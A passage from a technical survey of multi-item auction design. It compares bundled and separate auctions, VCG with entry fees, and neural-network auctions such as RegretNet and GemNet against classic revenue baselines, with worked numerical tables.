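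The general formulas are also too loose to show how well a method does in a particular sale. For two uniform items, the formula from Giannakopoulos and Hahn gives an upper bound of 1.31 on Rev, but no mechanism can earn more than 1, the buyer's average value for the two items together. Judging a mechanism for a given distribution requires a bound calculated for that distribution, for example from a well-chosen flow.

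All these guarantees require the buyer's values for different items to be independent. Babaioff and colleagues need independence to keep the variance of the total small, and Huang needs it to change one item at a time. With correlated values, both methods can earn an arbitrarily small share of Rev, even with two items. Babaioff and colleagues do prove that BRev is at most 5 ln m times SRev, however the values are correlated. They also construct correlated values for which dividing the items into several bundles earns more than the better of the two methods by a factor that grows with ln m.

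## Selling several items to several bidders

If a seller bundles her items when there are several bidders, one bidder gets all of them, even if other bidders value some of them more. This problem doesn't arise with a single buyer, because nobody else wants the items.

Suppose Ann values two paintings at 9 and 1, and Ben values them at 2 and 8. In separate second-price auctions, Ann wins the first for 2 and Ben wins the second for 1. The paintings are worth 17 in total to their new owners, and the seller earns 3. If the seller auctions them as a pair instead, both bidders value the pair at 10, so the seller earns 10, but the paintings are worth only 10 to the winner.

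With two bidders and no reserves, bundling never lowers revenue. Whether the items are sold separately or as a bundle, the winners' values plus the prices equal the sum of both bidders' values for both items, which is 20 here. If bundling lowers the winners' total value, it therefore raises revenue by the same amount.

A third bidder can reverse the comparison. If Carl values the paintings at 8 and 7, Ann has to pay 8 for the first and Ben 7 for the second, so separate auctions earn 15. If the seller bundles the paintings, Carl wins them but still pays only 10. Separate auctions bring high prices only if there is strong competition for each item, which can come from different bidders. A bundle auction brings a high price only if at least two bidders each value the whole set highly.

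### Two bidders and two items

Suppose two bidders' values for two items are all independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time, each item is worth more to a different bidder. Without reserve prices, bundling lowers the average total value of the items to their winners by 0.1, from 1.333 to 1.233, and raises average revenue by 0.1.

| | No reserve | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Separate auctions | 0.667 (VCG) | 0.833 (item-wise Myerson) |
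| One auction for the bundle | 0.767 | 0.839 (bundled Myerson) |

The last figure comes from treating the bundle as one item. A bidder's total value has a regular distribution, so Myerson's auction for the bundle is a second-price auction with a reserve. The best reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, so it is again √(2/3), or about 0.816. Each bidder's total falls below it with probability 1/3.

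| Total values | Probability | Average revenue without a reserve | Average revenue with a reserve of 0.816 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.816 | 1/9 | 0.435 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 4/9 | 0.544 | 0.816 |
| Both above 0.816 | 4/9 | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.767 | 0.839 |

The reserve adds 0.073 to the bundle's revenue, while reserves of 1/2 add 0.167 to the revenue from separate auctions. Bundled Myerson therefore earns less than 1% more than item-wise Myerson, compared with 9% more when there is only one buyer. With a third bidder, item-wise Myerson earns more, at 1.063 against 1.016.

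The seller can also combine the two methods by bundling the items unless the bidders' tastes differ strongly. In the auction that Okada and Mikami study, the seller subtracts a penalty of 1/3 from the total value of any allocation that splits the items. She then splits them only if each bidder's value for one of the items exceeds the other bidder's by at least 1/3, which happens about 10% of the time. If Ben bids 0.5 for the first item and 0.4 for the second, Ann can buy the pair for 0.9, the first item alone for 0.833 or the second alone for 0.733.

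This auction always sells both items and earns 637/810, or about 0.786. Without a penalty it would be VCG, and with a penalty of 1 it would be a second-price auction for the bundle. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues found the penalty of 1/3 in 2007 by searching a family of such auctions. Okada and Mikami prove that no DSIC auction that always sells both items earns more.

For values uniform between 0 and 1, this auction earns less than either method with a reserve, because the seller gains a lot by being able to withhold items. If the values are instead uniform between 10 and 11, leaving an item unsold wastes at least 10. The penalty is still 1/3, and adding the best reserve raises revenue by only about 0.00001.

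### More bidders for ten items

The difference between the methods is larger with ten items. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to design auctions for up to five bidders and ten items. The table shows what the classic methods earn if all values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The last column gives the total value if every item goes to the bidder who values it most. No individually rational auction can earn more than this.

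| Bidders | VCG | Item-wise Myerson | Bundled Myerson | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 3.45 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 4.53 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 5.31 | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 6.67 | 6.72 | 5.46 | 8.33 |

The bundle earns 38% more than separate prices with one buyer, but 19% less than separate auctions with five bidders. With five bidders, even VCG, which uses no information about the distributions, earns more than the bundle.

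Averaging explains both results. A single buyer's total value for ten items is usually close to 5, so the seller can charge a price that he will probably accept. But when several bidders compete, she wants to sell each item to someone with an unusually high value for it, and bidders with high values for some items usually have low values for others. With five bidders, the highest total averages only 6.06, so even if the seller could charge the bundle's winner his full value, she would earn less than the 6.67 from VCG. The bundle would need about fifty bidders to earn as much as VCG does with five.

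With three bidders, VCG and a second-price auction for the bundle both earn exactly 5 on average. The price is the middle of the three bidders' values. For a symmetric distribution, the middle value has the same average as a single bidder's value, whether the seller auctions one item or ten together.

Reserves also matter less as competition grows. In separate auctions, they add 2.50 to expected revenue with one bidder, 0.31 with three and 0.05 with five. The bundle's reserve of about 3.93 adds only 0.003 with three bidders, because the chance that all three bidders' totals fall below it is about one in 540.

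Thomas Palfrey began the comparison of bundled and separate auctions in 1983. *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information* (Stein, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) cites him for the result that separate Myerson auctions approach the optimum as the number of bidders grows. For example, when values are uniformly distributed, VCG with n bidders collects (n − 1)/n of the total value, which is 80% with five bidders and 95% with twenty. Item-wise Myerson earns slightly more, so it also approaches the total value, which is the most any mechanism can earn.

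Selling the bundle sometimes earns more than selling the items separately. In the earlier example of extremely high values, an item is worth at least t with probability 1/t. With n bidders and m such items, separate auctions earn nm on average. *Settling the Competition Complexity of Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (2024) shows that a second-price auction for the bundle earns more, by at least the order of m ln n. A bidder's favourite item often accounts for most of his total value, so bundling does not average away the high values as it does with uniform items. But as the number of bidders grows, the bundle's advantage shrinks as a share of revenue, because ln n grows much more slowly than n.

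Separate auctions can also come very close to the optimum without reaching it. Mikami considers items with finitely many possible values, where at least two items have a possible value between zero and their highest. With two or more bidders, separate auctions are optimal only if a seller with a single buyer would earn the most by pricing each item at its highest possible value. For two items worth 1 or H with equal probability, H must be at least 3, regardless of the number of bidders.

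If the condition fails, the seller can earn more by letting bids on one item affect the sale of another. For example, when two bidders tie for an item, she can use their bids on the other item to decide who gets it. She can then leave less profit to bidders with high values without giving them a reason to lie. The gain shrinks with more bidders but does not disappear.

### Entry fees

A seller can sell each item only to the bidder who values it most and still benefit from averaging across items. She runs VCG but charges each bidder an entry fee, which she sets using the other bidders' bids and the value distributions. A bidder who pays the fee can buy, at the second-highest bid, each item on which he bid the most. If he refuses to pay the fee, those items stay unsold.

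For instance, suppose Ann's rivals bid at most 0.2 for one item and 0.3 for another, and her entry fee is 0.4. If she values the items at 0.7 and 0.6, she would gain 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 from buying both before paying the fee, so she accepts the fee and pays 0.9 in total. If she values them at 0.5 and 0.3, she would gain only 0.3, so she refuses. Neither the fee nor the item prices depend on her bids, so the mechanism is DSIC. With a single bidder, the item prices are zero and the fee is a price for the bundle.

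Entry fees work well when bidders' gains are predictable. Suppose two bidders compete for a thousand items with independent uniform values. Under VCG, each bidder gains about 167 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the seller charges each bidder an entry fee of 149, each accepts with a probability of about 99%.

| Method | Revenue from 1,000 items and two bidders |
|---|---|
| VCG | 333 |
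| Item-wise Myerson | 417 |
| Bundled Myerson | 495 |
| VCG with a fee of 149 | 626 |
| Total value | 667 |

With two items, gains vary too much for a fixed fee to work well. The best one is about 0.14 and raises VCG's revenue from 0.667 to 0.699, well below the 0.833 from separate auctions with reserves. Fees that depend on the other bids can do better. But in *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications*, Yao proves that if all values are independent and have the same distribution, even Yao's mechanism with a fixed surcharge earns at least a constant share of the optimal revenue, regardless of the numbers of bidders and items.

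If the distributions differ, the seller can choose between separate Myerson auctions and VCG with entry fees that vary with the other bids. Yao gave the first proof of a constant guarantee for additive bidders with independent values, with a factor of 69. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* lowers the factor to 8 by proving that

optimal revenue ≤ 6 × revenue from separate Myerson auctions + 2 × revenue from VCG with entry fees.

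The proof starts with an upper bound from the flow method described earlier. A bidder's favourite item is the one for which his value exceeds the rivals' highest bid by the most. The flow replaces his value for this item with Myerson's virtual value and leaves his values for the other items unchanged. The proof then splits the upper bound into five parts.

| Part of the upper bound | At most |
|---|---|
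| Virtual values of favourite items | 1 × separate |
| Values of items for which a rival bids more | 1 × separate |
| Rivals' highest bids on a bidder's other items | 1 × separate |
| Unusually large gains over those bids | 1 × separate |
| Ordinary gains over those bids | 2 × separate + 2 × VCG with fees |

The last part determines the fee, with the other bids held fixed. Let r be the most the seller could earn from this bidder by pricing the items separately, at or above the rivals' highest bids. The total is the sum of the bidder's gains on individual items, leaving out any gain above r. The fee is the average of this total minus 2r. As in the proof by Babaioff and colleagues for a single buyer, the variance of the total is at most 2r², so the bidder accepts with probability at least 1/2.

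A factor of 8 guarantees only 12.5% of the optimal revenue, but the paper warns against reading such factors as forecasts. They are more useful for identifying methods that never fail badly. With ten uniform items and five bidders, item-wise Myerson earns 6.72, which is at least about 81% of the optimum because no auction can earn more than the total value of 8.33. Several papers lowered the factor for a single buyer in 2026, but the factor for several bidders appears to have stayed at 8. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026), which studies allocation when payments are wasted, still credits the same two papers with the guarantee for several bidders.

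### What dominant strategies cost

The guarantee compares two DSIC mechanisms with the best BIC mechanism, so a seller who uses only DSIC mechanisms can earn at least an eighth of the best BIC revenue. This slightly improves on Yao's earlier guarantee of a ninth.

The known examples show much smaller losses. In Yao's example with two bidders and two items worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, the best BIC mechanism earns 3.1875 and the best DSIC mechanism earns 3.125, while the bundle earns 2.8125.

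The best BIC mechanism earns more because it sells an item that the DSIC mechanism withholds. For example, both bidders may be of type (1, 2), meaning they value the first item at 1 and the second at 2. The DSIC mechanism then sells only the second item. Each bidder pays 1 for a half chance of getting it, so revenue is 2. Under the BIC mechanism, each bidder pays 1.5 for a half chance of getting both items, so revenue is 3. Revenue also rises by 1 if both bidders are of type (2, 1). The two cases have a total probability of 1/8, so average revenue rises by 0.125.

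But a bidder of type (2, 2) could now gain by claiming to be (1, 2). To prevent this, the seller lowers that bidder's price for the pair from 4 to 3.75 when the rival values exactly one item at 2. The rival does so with probability 1/4, so the discount costs the seller 0.0625 on average, half of what she gained.

The next table shows how much a bidder of type (2, 2) gains in the BIC mechanism.

| Rival's type | Gain from reporting (2, 2) | Gain from reporting (1, 2) |
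|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (2, 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

On average, he gains nothing by lying, but he would lie if he knew that his rival was of type (1, 2). A DSIC mechanism has to remove this incentive too, which would require a discount of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The larger discount would cost 0.125 on average and use up the whole gain from selling the extra item.

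Competition reduces the difference here as well. These revenues follow from Yao's formulas for two items worth 1 or 2.

| Bidders | Separate auctions | Best DSIC | Best BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000 | 3.125 | 3.188 |
| 3 | 3.500 | 3.547 | 3.609 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 3.880 | 3.905 |

With five bidders, the best BIC mechanism earns only 0.7% more than the best DSIC mechanism. If the higher value is 3 or more, rather than 2, separate auctions are optimal and the difference disappears. Yao proves that, for two items with two possible values, the best DSIC and BIC mechanisms earn the same exactly when separate auctions are optimal.

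Yao also finds almost the same 2% gap with continuous values, when two bidders' values are uniform on two ranges of equal length, from a to a + 1 and from 2a to 2a + 1, and a is large. For a seller facing such bidders, 2% seems a small loss in return for a guarantee that nobody can gain by learning the other bids.

### Replacing the best mechanism with more bidders

Bulow and Klemperer showed that, for one regular item, adding one bidder raises revenue at least as much as switching to the best auction design. In 2017, Alon Eden and colleagues began studying how many extra bidders a simple auction of several items needs to match the most that any mechanism could earn from the original bidders.

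For uniform items, VCG with 2n + 1 bidders earns n/(n + 1) per item, which equals the average highest value among n bidders. No mechanism can earn more than this from n bidders, so n + 1 extra bidders are enough for VCG to match any mechanism the seller could have used with the original n. In the ten-item table, VCG with three bidders earns 5.00, the average total value of the items to a single bidder.

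The number of extra bidders VCG needs can depend on how many items are for sale if the values are regular but can be extremely high. In the example of extremely high values, selling a bundle of m items to one bidder earns about m ln m, while VCG with N bidders earns mN, so VCG needs on the order of ln m bidders to match the bundle's revenue. *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions* (Beyhaghi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the general result for regular items. When there are fewer original bidders (n) than items (m), VCG needs on the order of n ln(m/n) extra bidders in the worst case.

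Beyhaghi and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger assumption than regularity, the number of extra bidders VCG needs has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of items. The assumption is that whenever a bidder's value rises by 1, his virtual value rises by at least α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. VCG then needs at most 11n/α extra bidders to match the original bidders' total value. Uniform and exponential distributions satisfy the assumption with α = 1. For α = 1, the number needed in the worst case approaches (e − 1)n, or about 1.72 extra bidders for each original one, as n grows.

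For example, if values are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the second-highest of four values averages 1.083. Three extra bidders are therefore enough for VCG to earn more, on average, than a single bidder's total value for all the items, however many there are.

The number of extra bidders needed when bundling depends heavily on whether the seller starts with one bidder or more. Huang proved that one extra bidder is enough when there is one original bidder and the items are regular. But Beyhaghi and colleagues show that with two or more original bidders, a second-price auction for the bundle may need a number of extra bidders that grows exponentially with the number of items, even if all values are uniform.

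In the example with a thousand items, VCG with entry fees earns about 626 from two bidders. For a bundle auction to earn as much, at least two bidders would usually have to value the bundle at around 626 or more. But a bidder's value for the bundle is almost always within 30 of 500, and the chance that it reaches 626 is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so no realistic number of bidders would be enough.

VCG needs only three extra bidders in the same example. With five bidders, it earns 667, as much as the items are worth to the original two. A seller with many such items and at least two bidders would therefore do better to recruit a few more bidders and auction the items separately than to recruit many more to bid on the bundle. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest that auctions combining VCG with bundling might need fewer extra bidders than either method alone, but they leave designing such auctions to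 future work.

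## Auctions learned by neural networks and the classic baselines

Nobody has a formula for the best auction of several items to several bidders, but a computer can search for a good one. In 2017 Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, a pair of neural networks that together act as an auction. They trained it on simulated bidders whose values are drawn from the distributions the seller knows.

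### How RegretNet works

Both networks take all the bids as input. For each item, the allocation network computes a score for each bidder and one for leaving the item unsold. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers to get probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 1 for two bidders and 0 for no sale become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

For each bidder, the payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bidder pays that fraction of his reported expected value. If he bid 0.8 for an item and wins it with probability 66.5%, his reported expected value is 0.532, and with a fraction of 0.6 he pays 0.319 on average. A truthful bidder never pays more than his expected value, so the auction is individually rational regardless of how the networks are trained.

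Truthfulness is harder to build in, so RegretNet only approximates it. Let uᵢ(vᵢ; b) be the gain of a bidder with true values vᵢ when the bids are b, and let v₋ᵢ be the other bidders' values. His expected regret is

rgtᵢ = E[ max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(vᵢ; (v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(vᵢ; (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) ],

the average, over all value profiles, of the most he could gain by reporting v′ᵢ instead of vᵢ. It is zero if the auction is DSIC.

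The first-price auction that halves each report, described earlier, shows how demanding this measure is. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, neither can gain on average by lying. But regret is calculated as if a bidder saw the other's report before choosing his own. A bidder with value 0.8 who faces a report of 0.2 could report just over 0.2 and pay 0.1 instead of 0.4, so his regret is 0.3. Averaged over all values, each bidder's regret is 0.125 and the auction's revenue is 0.333.

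Training adjusts the networks to minimize

−revenue + Σᵢ λᵢ rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ rgtᵢ)²,

where λᵢ and ρ are positive weights. After every hundred adjustments, the program raises each λᵢ by ρ times the bidder's remaining regret, so a violation that persists becomes more and more expensive. Early in training the networks mostly learn to raise revenue, and later they mostly learn to remove the incentives to lie.

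To calculate the regret, the program must find the most profitable lie for each bidder. It starts from a false report and changes it in small steps, each in a direction that increases the bidder's gain. During training, it takes 25 steps for each update of the networks. In the final test, it takes 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and keeps the most profitable lie it finds. This search can miss the best lie, and the measured regret is then too low.

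An older approach restricts each value to a few levels and finds the best auction with a linear program. For two bidders and three items with uniformly distributed values, five levels per value gave about 100,000 variables and four million constraints, and the program ran for 69 hours, compared with about nine for RegretNet. The linear program's auction had higher revenue, 1.53 against RegretNet's 1.291, but this doesn't show that it was better. Because it rounded bids to the nearest level, it had an average regret of 0.019 and sometimes charged bidders more than their values.

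### RegretNet's original results

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on one-buyer, two-item problems with known solutions. Measured regret was below 0.001 in all of them.

| Buyer's values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| Both uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Uniform between 4 and 16, and between 4 and 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Uniform over all pairs that total at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
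| Both uniform between 0 and 1, only one item wanted | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Both uniform between 2 and 3, only one item wanted | 2.137 | 2.137 |

The second case is the earlier example in which the best menu includes a lottery. RegretNet earned 0.5% less than the optimum there, but more than the 9.70 a seller can earn without lotteries. In two other cases it earned slightly more than any truthful mechanism can, which Dütting and colleagues attribute to its small remaining regret.

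For two bidders and two items with uniform values, where the optimum was unknown, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.878. This was 4.6% more than bundled Myerson's 0.839 and 1.9% more than the 0.862 that an earlier computer search had found among affine maximizers. Dütting and colleagues argued that regret was unlikely to explain the gain, because it had added only about 0.7% to revenue in the solved case with one buyer. This was a reasonable guess but not a proof, since the same regret may add more revenue in another auction.

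The largest tests had ten items with independent uniform values. The results for three and five bidders come from the 2019 conference version.

| Bidders | Item-wise Myerson | Bundled Myerson | RegretNet | Average regret | Gain over the better classic auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.495 | 3.457 | 3.461 | below 0.003 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5.310 | 5.009 | 5.541 | below 0.002 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 6.716 | 5.453 | 6.778 | below 0.005 | 0.9% |

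The gain is largest with three bidders. Competition is then too weak for separate auctions to collect most of the value, but selling the items as a bundle already gives many of them to someone other than the bidder who values them most. An auction that combines the two approaches can therefore raise more revenue than either.

The gain with one buyer is too small to mean much. Revenue in these tests is an average over 10,000 simulated sales, and for a bundle of ten items that average has a standard error of about 0.013, three times the gain. RegretNet also earned less than the Straight-Jacket Auction, which is exactly truthful and earns 3.478 from ten uniform items.

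*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) proposed a successor called RegretFormer, which uses attention layers, the building blocks of language models. The designer sets in advance how much regret is acceptable, and the resulting auction is still only approximately truthful.

### Menus for one buyer

Other networks can represent only truthful auctions, but they may be unable to represent the best truthful auction. An and Du describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and built-in guarantees.

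With one buyer, nothing important has to be given up. RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues presented alongside RegretNet, is simply a long menu. Entry j gives the items with probabilities αⱼ at a price βⱼ, and a buyer who reports values b gains

u(b) = max{0, max over j of (αⱼ·b − βⱼ)}.

Since a menu for one buyer is always truthful, training adjusts only the probabilities and prices. A small change in a price normally doesn't change which entry a buyer picks, so it would give the program little guidance. In training, the buyer therefore spreads his choice over several entries, with most weight on the best ones, but in the test he picks one. A menu for two items took about ten minutes to train, compared with 11 hours for RegretNet.

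Later tests compared RochetNet with the Straight-Jacket Auction, using about a billion simulated buyers to reduce sampling error.

| Uniform items | Separate prices | Bundle | Straight-Jacket Auction | RochetNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.54919 | 0.54918 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.87547 | 0.87546 |
| 6 | 1.500 | 1.920 | 1.94324 | 1.94322 |
| 10 | 2.500 | 3.448 | 3.47778 | 3.47772 |

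The Straight-Jacket Auction is conjectured, but not proven, to be optimal for seven to ten items. In these cases, RochetNet found almost the same prices and no better menu, which supports the conjecture.

RochetNet also helped Dütting and colleagues solve a new problem, in which the values (v₁, v₂) are equally likely to be any point of the triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 2) and (c, 1). They trained menus for several values of c, guessed the general rule from the results, and then proved it. If c is at most 1, the seller should offer only the bundle. If c is larger, she should charge 1 + c/3 for the bundle and also offer a lottery, which gives the buyer the second item and a 1/c chance of the first for 4/3. With c = 3, four ninths of buyers take the bundle for 2, four ninths take the lottery, and revenue is about 1.48.

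### Learned affine maximizers

RochetNet works for only one buyer, because if several bidders each chose from a menu, two could choose the same item. An affine maximizer avoids this problem by choosing a single allocation for everybody. AMenuNet, which Zhijian Duan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a network to choose the possible allocations, weights and bonuses. Its auctions are exactly truthful because they are affine maximizers.

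AMenuNet cannot choose auctions outside this family. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, it earned 0.863, hardly more than the 0.862 from the earlier search. The limit here probably comes from the family rather than the method of searching it. In a sale of three items to three bidders, Wang and colleagues found that AMenuNet gave one bidder an item that was worth nothing to him, although his rivals each valued it at 0.2.

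The loss depends on the distribution. It is zero in one of the solved cases below, because an affine maximizer can reproduce the best auction.

Affine maximizers have another weakness when bidders' values are correlated. Suppose there is one item, and two bidders' values always add up to 1. The seller can then work out each bidder's value from the other's bid, so she can sell to the higher bidder and charge him 1 minus his rival's bid, which is his value. This price falls as the rival's bid rises, but in an affine maximizer, a higher rival bid can never lower the winner's payment.

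*Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* therefore adds a second network, which sets an extra charge for each bidder based only on the other bidders' bids. As with Crémer and McLean's charges, truthful bidding is still best, but a bidder may end up worse off than if he had not taken part. Training penalizes such losses but doesn't rule them out. After training, the seller can let any bidder who would lose money leave with nothing and pay nothing. Truthful bidding remains best because the bidder's gain is now the larger of his old gain and zero, so a bid that maximizes the old gain also maximizes the new one.

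The next table shows revenue when bidders split a random total value for each item, usually very unevenly. The second column gives revenue from selling each item separately, using a learned auction that accounts for the correlation between bidders' values.

| Bidders and items | Separate learned auctions | AMenuNet | Extra charges | Extra charges, bidders may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.826 |
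| 2 and 5 | 1.969 | 1.881 | 2.366 | 2.269 |
| 3 and 10 | 3.312 | 3.136 | 3.621 | 3.562 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.267 | 1.212 | 1.321 | 1.308 |

The fair comparison uses the last column, whose figures exceed the better of the two baselines by 3% to 15%. When bidders split the totals more evenly, so that their values are less strongly correlated, the gain is 1% to 9%. The paper doesn't compare these auctions with selling the items as a bundle, which could be a strong alternative when two bidders compete for five items.

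### Menus for several bidders

GemNet uses a neural network to compute a menu for each bidder from the other bidders' bids alone. In principle, such menus can represent every truthful auction, including those that are not affine maximizers. During training, Wang and colleagues penalize menus when the bidders' preferred entries together allocate more than one unit of an item. Conflicts remain in less than 0.5% of cases, and they remove these by changing prices after training.

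Suppose Ann picks the first item. Ben values the items at 0.7 and 0.9, and his menu offers both for 1.1 or the second alone for 0.7. He would gain 0.5 from the pair and 0.2 from the second item, so he picks the pair, which includes the item Ann picked. If the seller raises the price of the pair by slightly more than 0.3, he takes only the second item. But she cannot raise it only for the bid that caused the conflict, because Ben's menu must not depend on his own bid. An optimization program therefore computes the smallest price changes that prevent conflicts for all of Ben's possible bids at once. A solution always exists, because in the worst case the program can make everything on the menu too expensive.

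The program can check only a grid of possible bids, so GemNet leaves a margin for the bids in between. Let ε be the distance between grid points, and suppose that a small change in the rivals' bids changes each probability on a menu by at most L times as much. Every bid is within ε/2 of a grid point, so a bidder's probability of getting an item can be at most εL/2 higher than at that point. If the probabilities of n bidders add up to at most 1 − nεL/2 at every grid point, their sum is at most 1 for all bids. A second margin ensures that bidders don't switch to other entries between grid points.

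These guarantees require extra computing time. For two bidders and two items, 3,527 of the 10,000 menus on the grid needed repairs. A straightforward program would have taken almost three hours per menu, or more than a year in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to about one second per menu, mostly by leaving alone the choices that caused no conflict. But the grid still grows exponentially with the numbers of bidders and items.

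The table compares the methods when all values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues do not report bundled Myerson, so those figures come from the formula for a second-price auction of the bundle with the best reserve price.

| Bidders and items | Item-wise Myerson | Bundled Myerson | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
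| 2 and 5 | 2.083 | 2.188 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.594 | 1.510 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3 and 5 | 2.656 | 2.506 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |

In the first three rows, GemNet earns about 5% more than the better classic auction, and AMenuNet earns 2% to 4% more. GemNet's 0.878 for two bidders and two items supports the argument that RegretNet's original 0.878 did not depend on regret, since GemNet's auction has none. However, the paper's text gives different figures, with 0.898 for this case and 1.655 for three bidders and three items.

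GemNet's 3.124 in the last row looks doubtful. If it is right, a seller with ten items could run this auction twice, once for each half of the items, and earn 6.25 from three bidders, while RegretNet's auction earns only 5.541 in the same setting. A misprint seems at least as likely as an improvement of that size. Even two runs of AMenuNet's five-item auction would earn 5.60, slightly more than RegretNet's, and would be exactly truthful.

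### Packages

The tests so far assume additive bidders, or bidders who want only one item. For these bidders, a lottery is fully described by the probability of getting each item, but those probabilities are not enough if items are worth more together. Suppose one lottery gives a bidder either the first two items or the third, with equal probability, and a second lottery gives each item independently with probability 1/2. Each item has the same chance in both lotteries, but a bidder who wants the first two items only as a pair gets them half the time in the first lottery and a quarter of the time in the second.

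With 150 items there are about 10⁴⁵ possible packages, too many for a menu to list a probability for each. *BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) instead uses a technique from image generators. It represents a package as a point whose coordinates are 1 for the items it contains and 0 for the rest, and trains a network to move any starting point gradually towards such a package. Each menu entry then needs only a few starting points, a probability for each, and a price. Training adjusts the starting points, and so the packages they lead to, to raise revenue. Because each entry contains only a few packages, the program can calculate the buyer's exact value for it and give him the entry he likes best, which makes the menu exactly truthful.

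For 50 to 150 items, BundleFlow earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much revenue as the rival methods. One rival sold all the items together at the best single price, which is the closest equivalent of bundled Myerson. Item-wise Myerson has no direct equivalent here, because an item's value depends on what else the buyer gets. The rival closest to it offered the smallest packages as well as the full set. Another rival was a version of RochetNet that draws each item in a lottery independently.

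BundleFlow's advantage came from lotteries. When Wang and colleagues allowed only one package per menu entry, revenue fell by up to 52.7%, to about the level of the competing methods. BundleFlow works for only one buyer. The optimal revenue for these sales is also unknown, so the factor of 2.23 may reflect weak competing methods as much as a good menu.

### What each baseline tests

A problem with a known optimal auction can be used to test whether a method finds the optimum. Yao's solution for two items, each with two possible values, is useful here because it covers several bidders. The table shows revenue from two bidders who value each item at 3 with probability 0.3 and at a higher amount otherwise.

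| Higher value | VCG | Item-wise Myerson | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer | Best DSIC auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.49 | 6.70 | 6.53 | 6.72 | 6.68 | 6.72 |
| 4 | 6.98 | 7.40 | 7.07 | 7.48 | 7.50 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 7.97 | 9.10 | 8.14 | 9.15 | 9.17 | 9.15 |
| 7 | 9.92 | 12.74 | 10.29 | 12.74 | 12.81 | 12.74 |

GemNet finds the optimum every time. AMenuNet earns 19% less in the last row because its training failed to find the best auction, which sells each item separately with a reserve of 7. An affine maximizer can do the same with a bonus for every unsold item, so the family of auctions AMenuNet searches is not too limited. This would have been hard to tell if the optimum weren't known.

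The figures for item-wise Myerson in this table follow from Myerson's formula. Wang and colleagues report much lower figures of 4.55, 5.46, 7.28 and 10.92. These cannot be right, because three are below VCG, and separate auctions with the best reserves never earn less than separate auctions with none. The error hides that AMenuNet earns less than item-wise Myerson in all four cases.

Where the optimal auction is unknown, a learned auction needs to beat both item-wise Myerson, which sells each item separately, and bundled Myerson, which sells all the items together. RegretNet's auction for one buyer and ten items earns 39% more than separate prices but only slightly more than a single bundle price. Its auction for five bidders earns 24% more than the bundle but is within 1% of separate auctions. Omitting one baseline can also mislead in less extreme cases. With two bidders and five items,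 GemNet earns 11% more than item-wise Myerson but less than 6% more than bundled Myerson.

Beating VCG is weaker evidence of high revenue, because VCG has no reserves. With two bidders and two uniform items, separate auctions with reserves earn 25% more than VCG. VCG is a better standard for efficiency and a useful check on training. In one version of Yao's problem with five bidders, AMenuNet earned 7.74, while VCG earned 7.94. VCG is itself an affine maximizer, with equal weights and no bonuses, so the network had learned a worse one.

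None of these tests includes VCG with entry fees, which earned much more than either version of Myerson's auction in the earlier thousand-item example. VCG with entry fees may become the hardest simple method to beat as learned auctions handle more items.

An approximately truthful auction should also be compared with an exactly truthful learned auction. Both can mix separate sale with bundling, so any difference in revenue comes from the quality of the search or from regret. With two bidders and two items with uniformly distributed values, RegretNet or its successor later earned 0.908, 3.4% more than the exactly truthful GemNet, with an average regret of 0.0005. The higher revenue could in principle come from a better auction, since nobody knows the optimum.

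For a single item, the maximum revenue is known. In one test, three bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 3 with probability 3/4, and uniform between 3 and 8 otherwise. Myerson's auction with ironing earns 2.368, the most any truthful auction can. GemNet earned 2.346. RegretNet or its successor earned 2.531, 7% above the maximum, although its measured regret was only 0.008. The 2.531 figure assumes that all three bidders report their true values, even though they can sometimes gain by misreporting them.

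## Whether a learned auction's reported revenue can be trusted

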